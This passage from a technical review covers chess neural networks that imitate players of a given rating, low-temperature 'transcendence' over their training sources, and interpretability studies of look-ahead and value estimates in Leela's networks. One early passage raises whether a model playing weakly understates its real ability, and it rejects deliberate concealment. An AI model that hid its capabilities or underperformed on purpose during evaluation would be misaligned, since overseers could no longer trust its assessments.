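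This fits the idea that a low rating leaves basic facts in place and reduces the influence of later calculations. But removing a head shows only how much it affects the move. At low ratings, the later heads might do the same work with less effect, which would be unused knowledge, or they might not do that work at all, which would be closer to lost knowledge. Maia-2 and Maia-3 also differ in design, so they may not have the same heads.

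### Playing weakly without hiding anything

Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing an AI system under one condition can understate its abilities. They also state that their experiments do not show deliberate concealment, and do not show that language models asked to act like beginners work in the same way.

Maia-2's task is the same at every rating: predict the move a person with that rating would play. It plays weak moves at low ratings because people with those ratings tended to play them, and nothing in its training would lead it to conceal its strength. For the same reason, its strong moves at high ratings are not evidence that it has started trying to win.

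The result makes it more plausible that Chess-GPT could have played better than it did after random openings. Maia-2 cannot lose track of the pieces in the same way, yet at low ratings it plays worse moves than it is capable of playing.

### Imitating a named player

A model can also imitate one person instead of a large group of players with the same rating. Frisoni and colleagues trained ten copies of the larger Chess-GPT model, each on one grandmaster's games, and all ten became stronger than the original. They scored between 57.8 and 65.6 points out of 100 against Stockfish at level 0, compared with the original's 54.1.

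The copies also became slightly better at predicting their own grandmaster. On games outside the training data, they matched an average of 48.3% of that player's moves, compared with 46.3% for the original model. Copies trained on other grandmasters averaged 46.6% on the same games, so most of the gain was specific to the player. The probabilities they gave to moves differed most in the opening, where grandmasters have well-known preferences, but continued to differ through the rest of the game.

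None of the copies came close to grandmaster strength. When the researchers ruled out illegal moves, the five best copies scored 76 to 79 points against the same weak opponent, which a grandmaster should beat almost every time. Training on a player's games can teach a network which moves that player prefers, but not how to work out moves beyond its own ability.

Ordinary players have usually played too few games to be modelled individually. An earlier method needed about 5,000 games from one person, and with 1,000 it made the predictions worse. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced the number to 20 by replacing Maia-2's vector for a rating band with a vector for an individual. They first trained the network on players with long histories. For a new player, they set the vector to a blend of the most similar players' vectors and then adjusted only that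 vector.

With 20 games, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 51.5% for the standard Maia-2 to 53.2%. The blend of similar players' vectors gave 51.7% before any adjustment. The gains are small partly because people don't always play the same move in the same position. The part of the system that finds similar players could still pick the right person out of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time from about 20 games.

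When the researchers plotted the starting vectors for new players, the points lay roughly along a line from weaker to stronger players, with some spread around it. The network thus seems to distinguish players mainly by strength and less by style. *Matilda* (2026) separates the two by adding a style vector to a model that already receives the rating.

A description in words can also replace the rating or the name. The chess model CHSM8 (Badanin, 2026) accepts prompts such as "You are Magnus Carlsen in his prime". A prompt for queenside castling raised the share of games in which it castled on that side from 13% to 94%. Another prompt is to attack at all costs and sacrifice material. Badanin notes that a model that follows this literally gives up pieces without a plan and loses to an accurate opponent, so a drop in rating could mean either that the model is following the prompt or that it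 is just playing badly.

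## ChessFormer: imitators that beat the players they learned from

The copies of Chess-GPT trained on grandmasters' games remained far weaker than the grandmasters, as is usual with imitation. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that an imitating system is meant to reproduce an expert's behaviour, not to outperform the expert. But a model trained on the games of weak players can become stronger than any of those players. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on the games of players rated below 1,000, and it played at about 1,450.

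### Three models with capped training games

Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion games that people had played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained several models of 50 million parameters each, and for each model kept only games by players below a certain rating. ChessFormer 1000 had no games in its training data by anyone rated above 1,000, while ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500 had caps of 1,300 and 1,500. (The models have no connection with Chessformer, the later network design behind Maia-3.)

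The training code came from Karvonen's Chess-GPT, and the method is much the same. The game records contain the moves and then the result, but no ratings. Because the result comes last, a model can't use it to predict a move, and only the earlier moves indicate how strong the players are.

To rate the models against opponents of known strength, the researchers first had Stockfish play several hundred games on Lichess against the original Maia bots, which already had ratings there. At 100 milliseconds per move, Stockfish's levels 1, 3 and 5 were rated 1,552, 1,842 and 2,142, with uncertainties of 45 to 59 points. (Frisoni and colleagues give similar figures for levels 1 and 5.) Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

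At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1,450 to 1,500. ChessFormer 1500 also reached about 1,500, no better than the best players in its data. The first two models exceeded the rating caps on their training data only at low temperatures. Temperature does not change the network, so the extra strength came entirely from how the program picked a move from the network's predictions.

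### Why plain sampling cannot beat the best player

The definition of transcendence compares a model with the best of its sources. Suppose there are k players, whom Zhang and colleagues call experts however weak they are. In each position x, player i chooses move y with probability fᵢ(y|x). Every move has a reward, such as the resulting chance of winning, and R(f) is the average reward of playing according to f over a set of test positions. A model f̂ transcends its sources if

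R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ),

where the maximum is over all k players.

Zhang and colleagues first consider an ideal model with unlimited data, where every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is then the average of the players' probabilities:

f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

At temperature 1, the program draws moves with exactly these probabilities. This is equivalent to picking one of the players at random for every move and playing what that player would play. The average reward is therefore the average of the players' rewards:

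R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

An average can't exceed the largest of its terms, so the ideal model can't beat the best player at temperature 1.

Zhang and colleagues remark that this might change if some players had more weight than others in some positions, and leave the question to later work. Chess models do seem to weight players unequally, since a model that infers skill gives more weight to strong players after a series of good moves. But unequal weights are not enough for a model to beat all the players it learned from. If one player is the best in every position, a model that gives that player all the weight only plays as well as that player.

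The result changes if different players are best in different positions. Suppose one player finds the best move in 90% of endgames and 30% of other positions, and another player does the reverse. If half the test positions are endgames, both average 60%. Now suppose each player supplies 80% of the training moves in the kind of position they are good at, perhaps because they steer their games towards it. At temperature 1, the model's chance of choosing the best move is then 80% × 90% + 20% × 30% = 78% in both kinds of position, which beats both players' average.

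A developer can also deliberately give some players more weight than others in training. The method in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) estimates how skilled each person in the data is and learns more from the skilled ones. On endgames from Lichess, a model trained this way lost an average of 3.27 pawns per move in Stockfish's evaluation, compared with 4.00 for plain imitation and 12.30 for random moves. Both trained models were very poor players, so the result is weak evidence about stronger ones.

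### The most probable move as a vote

Near temperature 0, the program plays the move with the highest average probability, which Zhang and colleagues compare to a majority vote among the players. They prove that if always playing this move earns more than the best player does, then some temperature above 0 is already low enough for transcendence. (Their formula applies the temperature to the probabilities instead of to their logarithms, but the limit near 0 is the same.)

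Whether the vote beats the best player depends on whether the players make the same mistakes. Suppose three players each find the best move 40% of the time and divide the other 60% equally between two errors that nobody else makes. The pooled prediction gives the best move 40% and each of the six errors 10%, so the most probable move is always right. If all three instead make the same error 60% of the time, the most probable move is always wrong. The chance that the model plays the best move is as follows:

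| Errors the players make | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two errors each, all different | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| One error each, all different | 40% | 57% | 100% |
| One error, shared by all | 40% | 31% | 0% |

In the top row, a model of one player would do equally well at a temperature near 0, because that player chooses the best move 40% of the time and each error only 30%. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version of this for one expert who usually plays perfectly but sometimes picks a move at random. A model of this expert outperforms the expert at a low temperature, since random mistakes never become the most probable move. The middle row does require several players, because each one alone makes a particular error 60% of the time. In the pooled prediction, each error falls to 20% and the best move stays at 40%.

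Another proof in the paper covers players with different specialities, who play perfectly in their own kind of position and at random elsewhere. With five such players and 30 legal moves, averaging their move probabilities gives a single best move about 23% and every other move about 3%. The best move is therefore the most probable, even though four of the five players are guessing. People don't guess evenly among the legal moves, so the proof shows what is possible in principle rather than what to expect from Lichess players.

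In a blog post also called *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) illustrate the idea with a beginner who plays chess in front of an audience of players rated 1,000. Before each move, everyone in the audience shouts a suggestion and the beginner plays the loudest one. Most of the audience will miss something during a game, but if they miss different things, the beginner should play better than any of them.

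Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues had already given the same explanation for their own Maia bots. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of players rated 1,100, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

Their post also gives evidence that some mistakes don't average out. In one position, the Maia networks predict that players below about 1,500 will choose a tempting but wrong pawn move. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. The vote cannot remove these blunders because they are the most probable moves, and a low temperature makes the model play them more consistently.

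The position with the tempting pawn move would be a good test of whether ChessFormer 1000 imitates players or chooses moves because they lead to a win. If it imitates, it should play the wrong move more often at a low temperature than at temperature 1. Otherwise, it should avoid the move at any temperature, provided it can work out why the move fails. The rating alone isn't enough to tell, since the vote explains how an imitator can outplay its sources without aiming to win.

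### Where the gain falls

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the low temperature helps at each move. ChessFormer 1000 played 100 games against Stockfish level 1 at a temperature of 0.001. For each of its moves, the researchers drew 100 alternatives from the same network at temperature 1, in the same position, and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. They also compared the moves with Stockfish's own preferences:

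| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | Among its first three | Among its first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The lowest temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Most positions gained little and some gained more than 5 points, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents blunders. In a quiet position, several moves are about equally good, so the choice hardly matters, but when a piece is under attack, a single careless move can lose the game.

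Even at the lowest temperature, the model played Stockfish's first choice less than a third of the time. It became stronger by avoiding bad moves more than by finding the best ones.

The measurement leaves out one possible benefit of a low temperature. All the alternatives came from positions the model had reached by playing its most probable moves, so they followed a game with relatively few blunders. In a game played entirely at temperature 1, the model would blunder more often, and if its predictions depend on the skill shown so far, those blunders would make further blunders more probable. The full difference between the two temperatures could therefore be larger than the gain at each move suggests.

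Sampling moves can weaken other kinds of chess networks too. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) compared ten versions of a network that plays without searching ahead. When each version played its most probable move, their ratings differed by only about 30 points. When each version instead sampled from its move probabilities, the ratings differed by about 670 points, and the versions that concentrated probability on fewer moves did better.

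### Why ChessFormer 1500 did not pass its cap

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 failed because its training games were not diverse enough. They propose that a player rated 1,000 plays like a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, so removing the mistakes gives play at about 1,500. But a player rated 1,500 does not play like a careless player rated 2,000, because the stronger player knows more.

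To check this, they measured how widely players' choices varied in the same position. The measure is the entropy of the moves played, divided by the highest value it could have:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂ n

Here p(y) is the share of players who chose move y, and n is the number of legal moves. H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. In the three-player example, with 20 legal moves, H is 0.58 when each player has two separate errors and 0.22 when all three share one error.

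The researchers sampled a million games from each of the three training sets and found that diversity fell as the cap rose. This supports their explanation only weakly. They could use only positions that occurred more than 100 times, about 3,000 for each set. Most positions after move 16 are unique, so the measure covers mainly openings and some endgames, and leaves out the middlegames where many blunders occur. Players also vary in the opening because there are several good moves, and entropy doesn't distinguish this from a variety of errors.

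A simpler explanation is that a network of this size, trained in this way, can't play much better than 1,500. All three models reached roughly the same rating although their caps differed by 500 points. The larger of Karvonen's models, which has the same number of parameters as these three and learned from players with an average rating of 1,690, reached about 1,400 against Stockfish. If the network can't work out better moves than that, training it on stronger players won't help. Training a much larger network on the same games below 1,500, to see whether it passed the cap, would help separate the explanations.

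A larger network would probably raise the limit without removing it. Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, has 355 million parameters and learned from players of all strengths. When set to imitate players rated 2,500 and play its most probable move, it performed at 2,260 against opponents rated about 2,500. It was much stronger than ChessFormer but well below the players it was supposed to imitate.

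Strong players' moves depend more on calculation, which is difficult to learn by copying the moves alone. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues added a search through possible continuations to the original Maia networks. With the best setting for each network, the share of human moves predicted correctly rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated 1,100 and from 53.2% to 54.3% for those rated 1,900. The search helped more with the stronger players, presumably because they do more such calculation themselves. Pooling the predictions of a network that doesn't calculate can't replace that calculation.

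### Whether the original Maia bots outplay their bands

Zhang and Malach got the idea for their research from noticing that the Maia bot trained on players rated 1,100 to 1,199 consistently reached a rating of about 1,500. The original Maia, introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), consists of separate networks for different rating bands. Anderson and colleagues wrote that each network plays above its band, and Maia Chess repeats the claim on the project's software page.

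The bots' ratings support it for the lowest band but not for the highest. Three of the nine play publicly, and their pages have shown these ratings at various times:

| Trained on players rated | Bullet | Blitz | Rapid | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100–1,199 | 1,520 | 1,459 | 1,530 | 1,576 |
| 1,500–1,599 | 1,657 | – | 1,662 | – |
| 1,900–1,999 | – | 1,644 and 1,686 | – | – |

The fastest category is bullet, where players may have only a minute or two for the whole game, and the slowest is classical. Lichess keeps a separate rating for each category.

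The 1100 bot's Lichess ratings in bullet, rapid and classical are more than 300 points above the rating band it imitates. Its blitz rating there is 1,459, about 260 points above the band. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) recorded it at 1,487. The 1500 bot's Lichess rating is only about 60 points above its band, and the 1900 bot's Lichess blitz ratings are more than 200 points below its band.

Training on players 800 points stronger therefore produced a bot only about 200 points stronger in blitz. In a Lichess post, a user who tested the networks on puzzles reported even smaller differences. With credit given for any puzzle where at least the first move was correct, the 1100, 1500 and 1900 networks had performance ratings of 1,411, 1,434 and 1,435. As with ChessFormer, the networks reach similar strength whether they learn from weak or fairly strong players, so they look better than the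 weak players they imitate and worse than the stronger ones.

Jacob and colleagues had drawn the same conclusion from the bots' ratings. They also noted that the 1900 bot came closest to its players in bullet, where people have little time to calculate and must rely on intuition.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

ChessFormer's ratings come from games against Stockfish, not against people. A weakened engine makes different mistakes than a person does. One participant in the Allie study praised Allie for making human mistakes, unlike the absurd ones they associated with Stockfish level 1. A model might therefore do better or worse against a weakened engine than against a person of the same rating.

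Games against the two stronger levels also provide little information. By the usual formula, a model rated 1,450 should score about 10 points in 100 games against level 3 and about 2 against level 5, so its rating depends mostly on the games against level 1.

These problems are probably too small to matter for ChessFormer 1000. A player rated 1,000 should score about 4% against Stockfish level 1, while one rated 1,450 should score about 36%. An error of 50 points in Stockfish's rating can't explain that difference. ChessFormer 1300's lead over its cap is smaller, around 200 points, so it is less certain. ChessFormer 1500 failed to beat its cap, but it came close enough that a small error could change that result.

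Ratings against people also have this problem. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a forum post about a network trained on engine evaluations, discusses why that network's Lichess rating depended on whether it played people or other bots. People tend to resign lost games, whereas a bot plays on and sometimes draws. The people who challenge bots may also be atypical players.

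In the study of Allie, people on Lichess played 7,483 blitz games against several imitators, including a version of Maia that switched to the network closest to the opponent's rating. The ratings in the table are estimates of how well each imitator performed:

| Imitator | Against players rated about 1,100 | Against players rated about 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, closest network | 1,251 | 2,138 |
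| Allie, at opponent's rating, temperature 1 | 1,134 | 2,136 |
| Allie, at 2,500, most probable move | 1,799 | 2,260 |

Against the weaker players, Allie at temperature 1 played at almost exactly the level it was imitating, as expected from the proof about plain sampling. The version that always played its most probable move was much stronger, but it was also imitating much stronger players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

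Maia's results depend heavily on its opponents. Against players rated 2,500, the network closest to their level, Maia 1900, performed at 2,138, although its public bot has had blitz ratings of only 1,644 and 1,686. Strong players may have taken the games less seriously, and a few lucky results against much stronger opponents can raise a performance rating a lot. The public ratings come from a broader range of opponents and are probably better evidence, but they don't establish how the 1900 bot compares with the players in its rating band.

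Some of the mistakes in the training games may come from lack of time rather than lack of skill. Most online games are fast, and in blitz most moves take less than five seconds. Monroe and colleagues removed moves from their training data once a player had less than 30 seconds left, because such moves are less predictable. Zhang and colleagues mention only rating as a criterion for selecting games. Hurried mistakes are likely to be scattered, so the vote would be especially effective at removing them.

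ChessFormer 1000 may therefore play better than the players it learned from did under time pressure, but not necessarily better than they could with time to think. Its rating still holds, since the players earned theirs under the same time pressure, but the result is less surprising because the model may only have recovered moves that many of the players could have found with more time.

It is also uncertain how far the result extends beyond chess. Zhang and colleagues tested several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages and found that the models answered better at lower temperatures. They did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so the experiment did not test transcendence. In a small simulation with five artificial experts, a model beat the best of them when the temperature was low and the experts' errors differed widely. Jacob and colleagues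 report that in the board game Go, networks that only imitate had not passed a middling expert level on game servers, even when trained on top players' games.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways a model can outperform its sources. In denoising, the sources make different errors, and the model's most probable answer avoids them. In selection, the sources know different things, and the model follows whichever source is likely to be right on a given question. In generalization, no source could answer the question, and the model combines knowledge from several of them.

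Abreu and colleagues tested each route with an invented world in which people and places had made-up names. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs about this world, partly true and partly false. The researchers trained language models on the paragraphs and asked the models to complete statements of fact.

To test denoising, they gave each expert the correct version of a fixed share of the facts and a randomly chosen false version of the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the statements correctly when it gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. The experts' false beliefs were independent by design, so a vote can correct them much more easily than it can correct the mistakes of human chess players.

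In the selection experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and had the experts write mostly about the subjects they knew. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but with enough experts the model's answers were almost perfectly accurate. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that selection can work only if, on average, the expert who is better on a question is also more likely to have written about it. The endgame example above meets this condition. But their experiment again gave each expert separate false beliefs, so a vote could also have contributed to the result.

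Generalization was much harder. The model had to answer questions that linked two facts known to different experts, such as who the mother of a town's mayor is when one expert knows the mayor and another knows the mayor's mother. After training on 80,000 examples of linked facts, each known to a single expert, it answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. More varied wording of the individual facts raised the model's accuracy to 37%. When the model wrote out the linking fact before answering, it got more than 60% right, but each step then needed only a fact that some expert knew.

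Abreu and colleagues classify the chess result as denoising, and its dependence on temperature supports this. Selection can improve play even at temperature 1, but the ChessFormer models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. Selection may still have helped a little, for instance if players reached the positions they understood best more often than other players did.

The comparison with a vote is also less literal in chess than in the experiments with invented facts. After the opening, almost every position is new, so there are no earlier players' moves to count as votes. The network has to generalize from players' moves in other positions to estimate what they would do in this one. Unlike the questions about linked facts, this does not require combining knowledge that no single player had.

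Zhang and colleagues caution that the result is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. They write that they found "just denoising of errors", not new abstract reasoning. Commenters on a LessWrong post about *Transcendence* thought the name was too grand for a simple averaging effect. One pointed out that simple statistical formulas often outperform the experts whose judgments they were built to predict. Another objected that the benefit disappears among the strongest sources, where outperforming people would matter most.

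## Whether chess networks evaluate positions and look ahead

Averaging out blunders explains how ChessFormer can beat the players whose games it learned from, but not what the network computes when it predicts a move. A network that chose moves because they lead to a win would need to estimate who is winning (researchers call this estimate a value), represent the moves to come, and base its choice on both. If researchers changed the network's internal value for a continuation, its move should change to match.

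A network that evaluates positions and looks ahead could still be imitating strong players, since they do both and doing the same may help it predict their moves. But if researchers found neither an estimate of a position's value nor a representation of future moves in a network, it would be hard to argue that it chooses moves for their consequences. Most of the evidence comes from networks that learned from strong chess programs, not from human game records.

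### Copying moves or predicting values

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one type of network either to copy good moves or to predict values. They took 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning in each position and after each legal move. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion move evaluations and is unrelated to the language model ranking of the same name. The networks received only the current position, not the game record.

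The researchers compared three training targets on a small network with 9 million parameters:

- One version predicted the chance of winning after a given move. A program ran it on every legal move and played the move with the highest estimate.
- Another predicted the chance of winning in a given position. The program ran it on every position it could reach in one move and chose the worst one for the opponent.
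- The third predicted only which move Stockfish rated best, and played its own most probable move.

| Training target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Relative rating, same games | Relative rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

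The ratings are relative to the copying version. A million games provide about 1.6 billion move evaluations but only 55 million positions, so the version trained on move evaluations had far more to learn from. With 40 million examples each, the two value versions were about equally strong, and both were still about 250 points ahead of the copying version, which corresponds to scoring about 81% against it.

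Ruoss and colleagues think the copying version did worse mainly because its training data contained less information. The data gave the best move but not how much better it was than the alternatives. They suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences among all the moves would close most of the gap.

The value versions also did more calculation during play, because the program ran them once for every legal move, or about 30 times per turn. In the same study, the network of Leela Chess Zero had a tournament rating of 2,292 when it played its most probable move, and the same network had a rating of 2,418 when a program compared its values after each legal move. Part of the gap between the training targets may therefore come from how the program uses the network.

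The comparison does not show that a network trained to copy moves lacks internal value estimates, since the researchers did not look for any. All three versions also learned from Stockfish's judgments, and none learned to predict human moves. In the value versions, the network only supplies estimates, and the pursuit of a win takes place in the surrounding program, which picks the move with the highest estimate.

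### Trouble finishing won games

The largest value network, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess. But the value networks sometimes failed to finish games they were clearly winning. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate. Ruoss and colleagues converted all such reports to a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three had the same value as a mate in five.

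In a game against a person rated 2,145, the smallest network passed over a check that forced mate in three and played one that forced mate in five. The slower mate would still win, but on the next turn the network had no record of its previous moves and could switch to another plan. Each delay gave it another chance to make a mistake, which could lead to a draw or even a loss.

If the network's top five moves all had an estimated chance of winning above 99%, and Stockfish agreed, the researchers had Stockfish choose among them. They also needed a rule for draws by repetition, which the network could not detect from the current position alone.

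A system that always picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning can still fail to win, so a language model's failure to finish a won game is weak evidence that it is only imitating. Copying Stockfish's moves would not necessarily have avoided the problem, because when several moves tied for best, the researchers chose one arbitrarily as the move to copy.

The values were also less useful in unfamiliar positions. The smallest network's rating against other programs fell from 2,054 in ordinary chess to 1,539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game.

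### How researchers found a future move in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's network represents moves beyond the next one, without the search that normally accompanies it. The network takes in a position and outputs move probabilities in a single pass through 15 layers.

Leela's network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about later moves at the squares involved in those moves.

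In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network looks ahead, the activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6, even though nothing moves to h4 on that turn.

The researchers needed positions that simple rules of thumb would not solve. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept those where Leela's network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%, while a much smaller network gave them no more than 10%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, which left about 22,500 puzzles.

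They then used a method called activation patching:

1. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that made the winning move bad. They chose changes that affected Leela's choice a lot but hardly affected the smaller network's.
2. They ran Leela's network on both boards and saved the activations.
3. They ran it on the original board again, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the changed board.
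4. They measured how far the probability of the winning move fell.

If the probability falls sharply, the replaced activations contained information the network needed to choose the winning move. In early layers, the square where the board had changed mattered most, as expected. The landing square of the third move became important in the middle layers, and the landing square of the first move became important in the late layers.

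In layer 10, replacing the activations at the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. (Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability.) A fall of 1.88 would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same at the most influential square in each puzzle, other than the three already mentioned, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

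The researchers also found a path by which this information could reach the first move. One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. This connection is controlled by a single number, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. When the researchers set it to zero, the log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

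Other heads follow the movement of particular kinds of piece, such as knights or rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers took the heads for the kind of piece that makes the third move and stopped them from passing on information from the square where that piece lands. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of those puzzles. Blocking heads for other kinds of piece had little effect, so the network seems to work out what the piece could do after it lands.

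The researchers also trained a probe to identify the third move from the activations, given the landing square of the first. It was right up to 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The probe shows that the activations contain information about the third move, and the patching and blocking experiments show that the network's choice of move depends on that information.

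### How far the look-ahead goes

The puzzles favour look-ahead by design, so the experiments don't show how often Leela's network uses it in ordinary positions. In 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the squares differed. The researchers also found that the square of the opponent's reply was not similarly important, and they don't know why.

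Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended their work and found evidence that the network considers more than one line. The network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but this depended heavily on the position.

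Leela's training affects what these findings mean for language models. A program plays against itself, searching through possible continuations before each move. One output of the network learns to predict how much of the search went to each move, and another learns to predict the result of the game. The network is therefore designed to estimate who is winning, and it learns its moves from a search that favours those that seem to lead to a win.

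The network in these experiments nevertheless learned its move probabilities by imitating search results from an earlier model. It seems to have learned some look-ahead because that helped it predict those results. A language model trained on games between strong human players might learn look-ahead for the same reason. Look-ahead would probably help less in predicting beginners' games, where more of the moves involve little calculation.

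Jenner and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's network may look ahead too, since it is similar to Leela's in design and strength, but they did not test this.

### Winning moves that the network discards

The third condition was that the choice of move depends on the value and the look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found many positions where the network that Jenner and colleagues studied seems to find a winning move and then plays a different one.

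Researchers read off the network's preferred move after every layer by skipping the contributions of the later layers. These moves became stronger with depth, reaching a rating of 1,670 just before the final layer and 2,268 after it. But in 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer preferred the winning move and the final output was a different move. The solution included a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captured a piece nor gave check.

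The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. A probe identified the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Blocking the connection in layer 12 again made the winning move less probable.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play too strongly. To test this, they steered the network just before its final layer so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had discarded. On a general set of puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger gain than steering with random vectors produced.

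This is good evidence that the preference for safety causes many of the failures. The preference may still help in ordinary games, where sacrifices are mistakes more often than in puzzles.

The search that the network learned to imitate does not cause the failures. When the researchers ran this search on the discarded puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its effort to the winning move, so a perfect imitator would have played that move nearly every time.

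The network's own value output also favoured the winning move in 97.0% of the discarded puzzles. This does not show that the network ignored its own evaluation, because the researchers obtained these values by running it on the positions after each move. When it chose its move, it had run only on the position before the move. It can give the position after the winning move a high value without having that value available when it chooses.

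*Beyond Search-Imitation* provides evidence for this explanation from BT4, a newer Leela network. The study looked at positions where BT4 chose a wrong move but learned the right one after further training. Before that training, BT4's value output typically rated these positions as about even, with a median of 0.02 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). But in five of the six such positions that the study examined closely, the value output did distinguish the winning move from the one BT4 played when it was given the positions those moves led to.

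Leela's network therefore evaluates positions and looks ahead to some extent, but its choice of move does not reliably follow from these abilities. A program that uses the same network to evaluate the position after each legal move, then picks the move with the best value, plays better. This may be because its choice depends directly on the network's evaluations.

### Tracing single decisions in BT4

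Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) also studied BT4 in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke down each layer's calculations into features, much as Jiao and colleagues had done with Maia-2's activations. They could then change individual features and follow the effects through to the move.

Some features in the last layer indicate who is winning. When one of them was active, BT4 rated the position above 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 89.9% of cases. When another was active, the rating was below −0.8 in 83.1% of cases. These features are not surprising, because BT4 has a value output and so has to represent values somewhere. The researchers did not show that changing the features alters which move BT4 prefers.

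The evidence is stronger for features that represent threats and defences. In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. A black rook defends the square next to h7 but not h7 itself. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature for the rook's defence onto h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. The move's probability therefore depended partly on whether Black could recapture, as it should if BT4 takes the consequences into account.

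But the probability of the winning move also depended on an irrelevant piece, one of White's own pawns far from the checkmate. When the researchers removed the feature for this pawn, the probability rose to 90.6%. They think the pawn made the queen seem well protected, so moving the queen seemed less urgent. A player who had worked out that the capture gives checkmate would have no reason to consider this pawn.

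In another position, BT4 played the combination that Jenner and colleagues had used as an example, a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook checkmate on h4. Features for a rook attack on h4 were active while BT4 chose the knight move, and the researchers could trace the features' influence back to g6. This supports the earlier finding in a newer network, but in only one position.

Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind BT4's two most probable moves across many positions. On average, only about 7% of the most influential features for either move were influential for both. BT4 therefore seems to work on several moves at once, using largely separate features for each, but this doesn't show that it estimates a value for each move and picks the best.

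### Rewarding wins directly

*Beyond Search-Imitation* tested the effect of further training a network to win after it had learned by imitation. BT4 played against itself without search, and the training made moves more probable if they led to better positions, as judged by BT4's own value output or the result of the game. The researchers tried eight versions.

| Network | Puzzles solved | Change in rating |
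|---|---|---|
| Original BT4 | 93.9% | 0 |
| Eight versions trained by self-play | 94.0% to 94.9% | −6 to +17 |
| Version trained on puzzle solutions | 96.8% | −258 |

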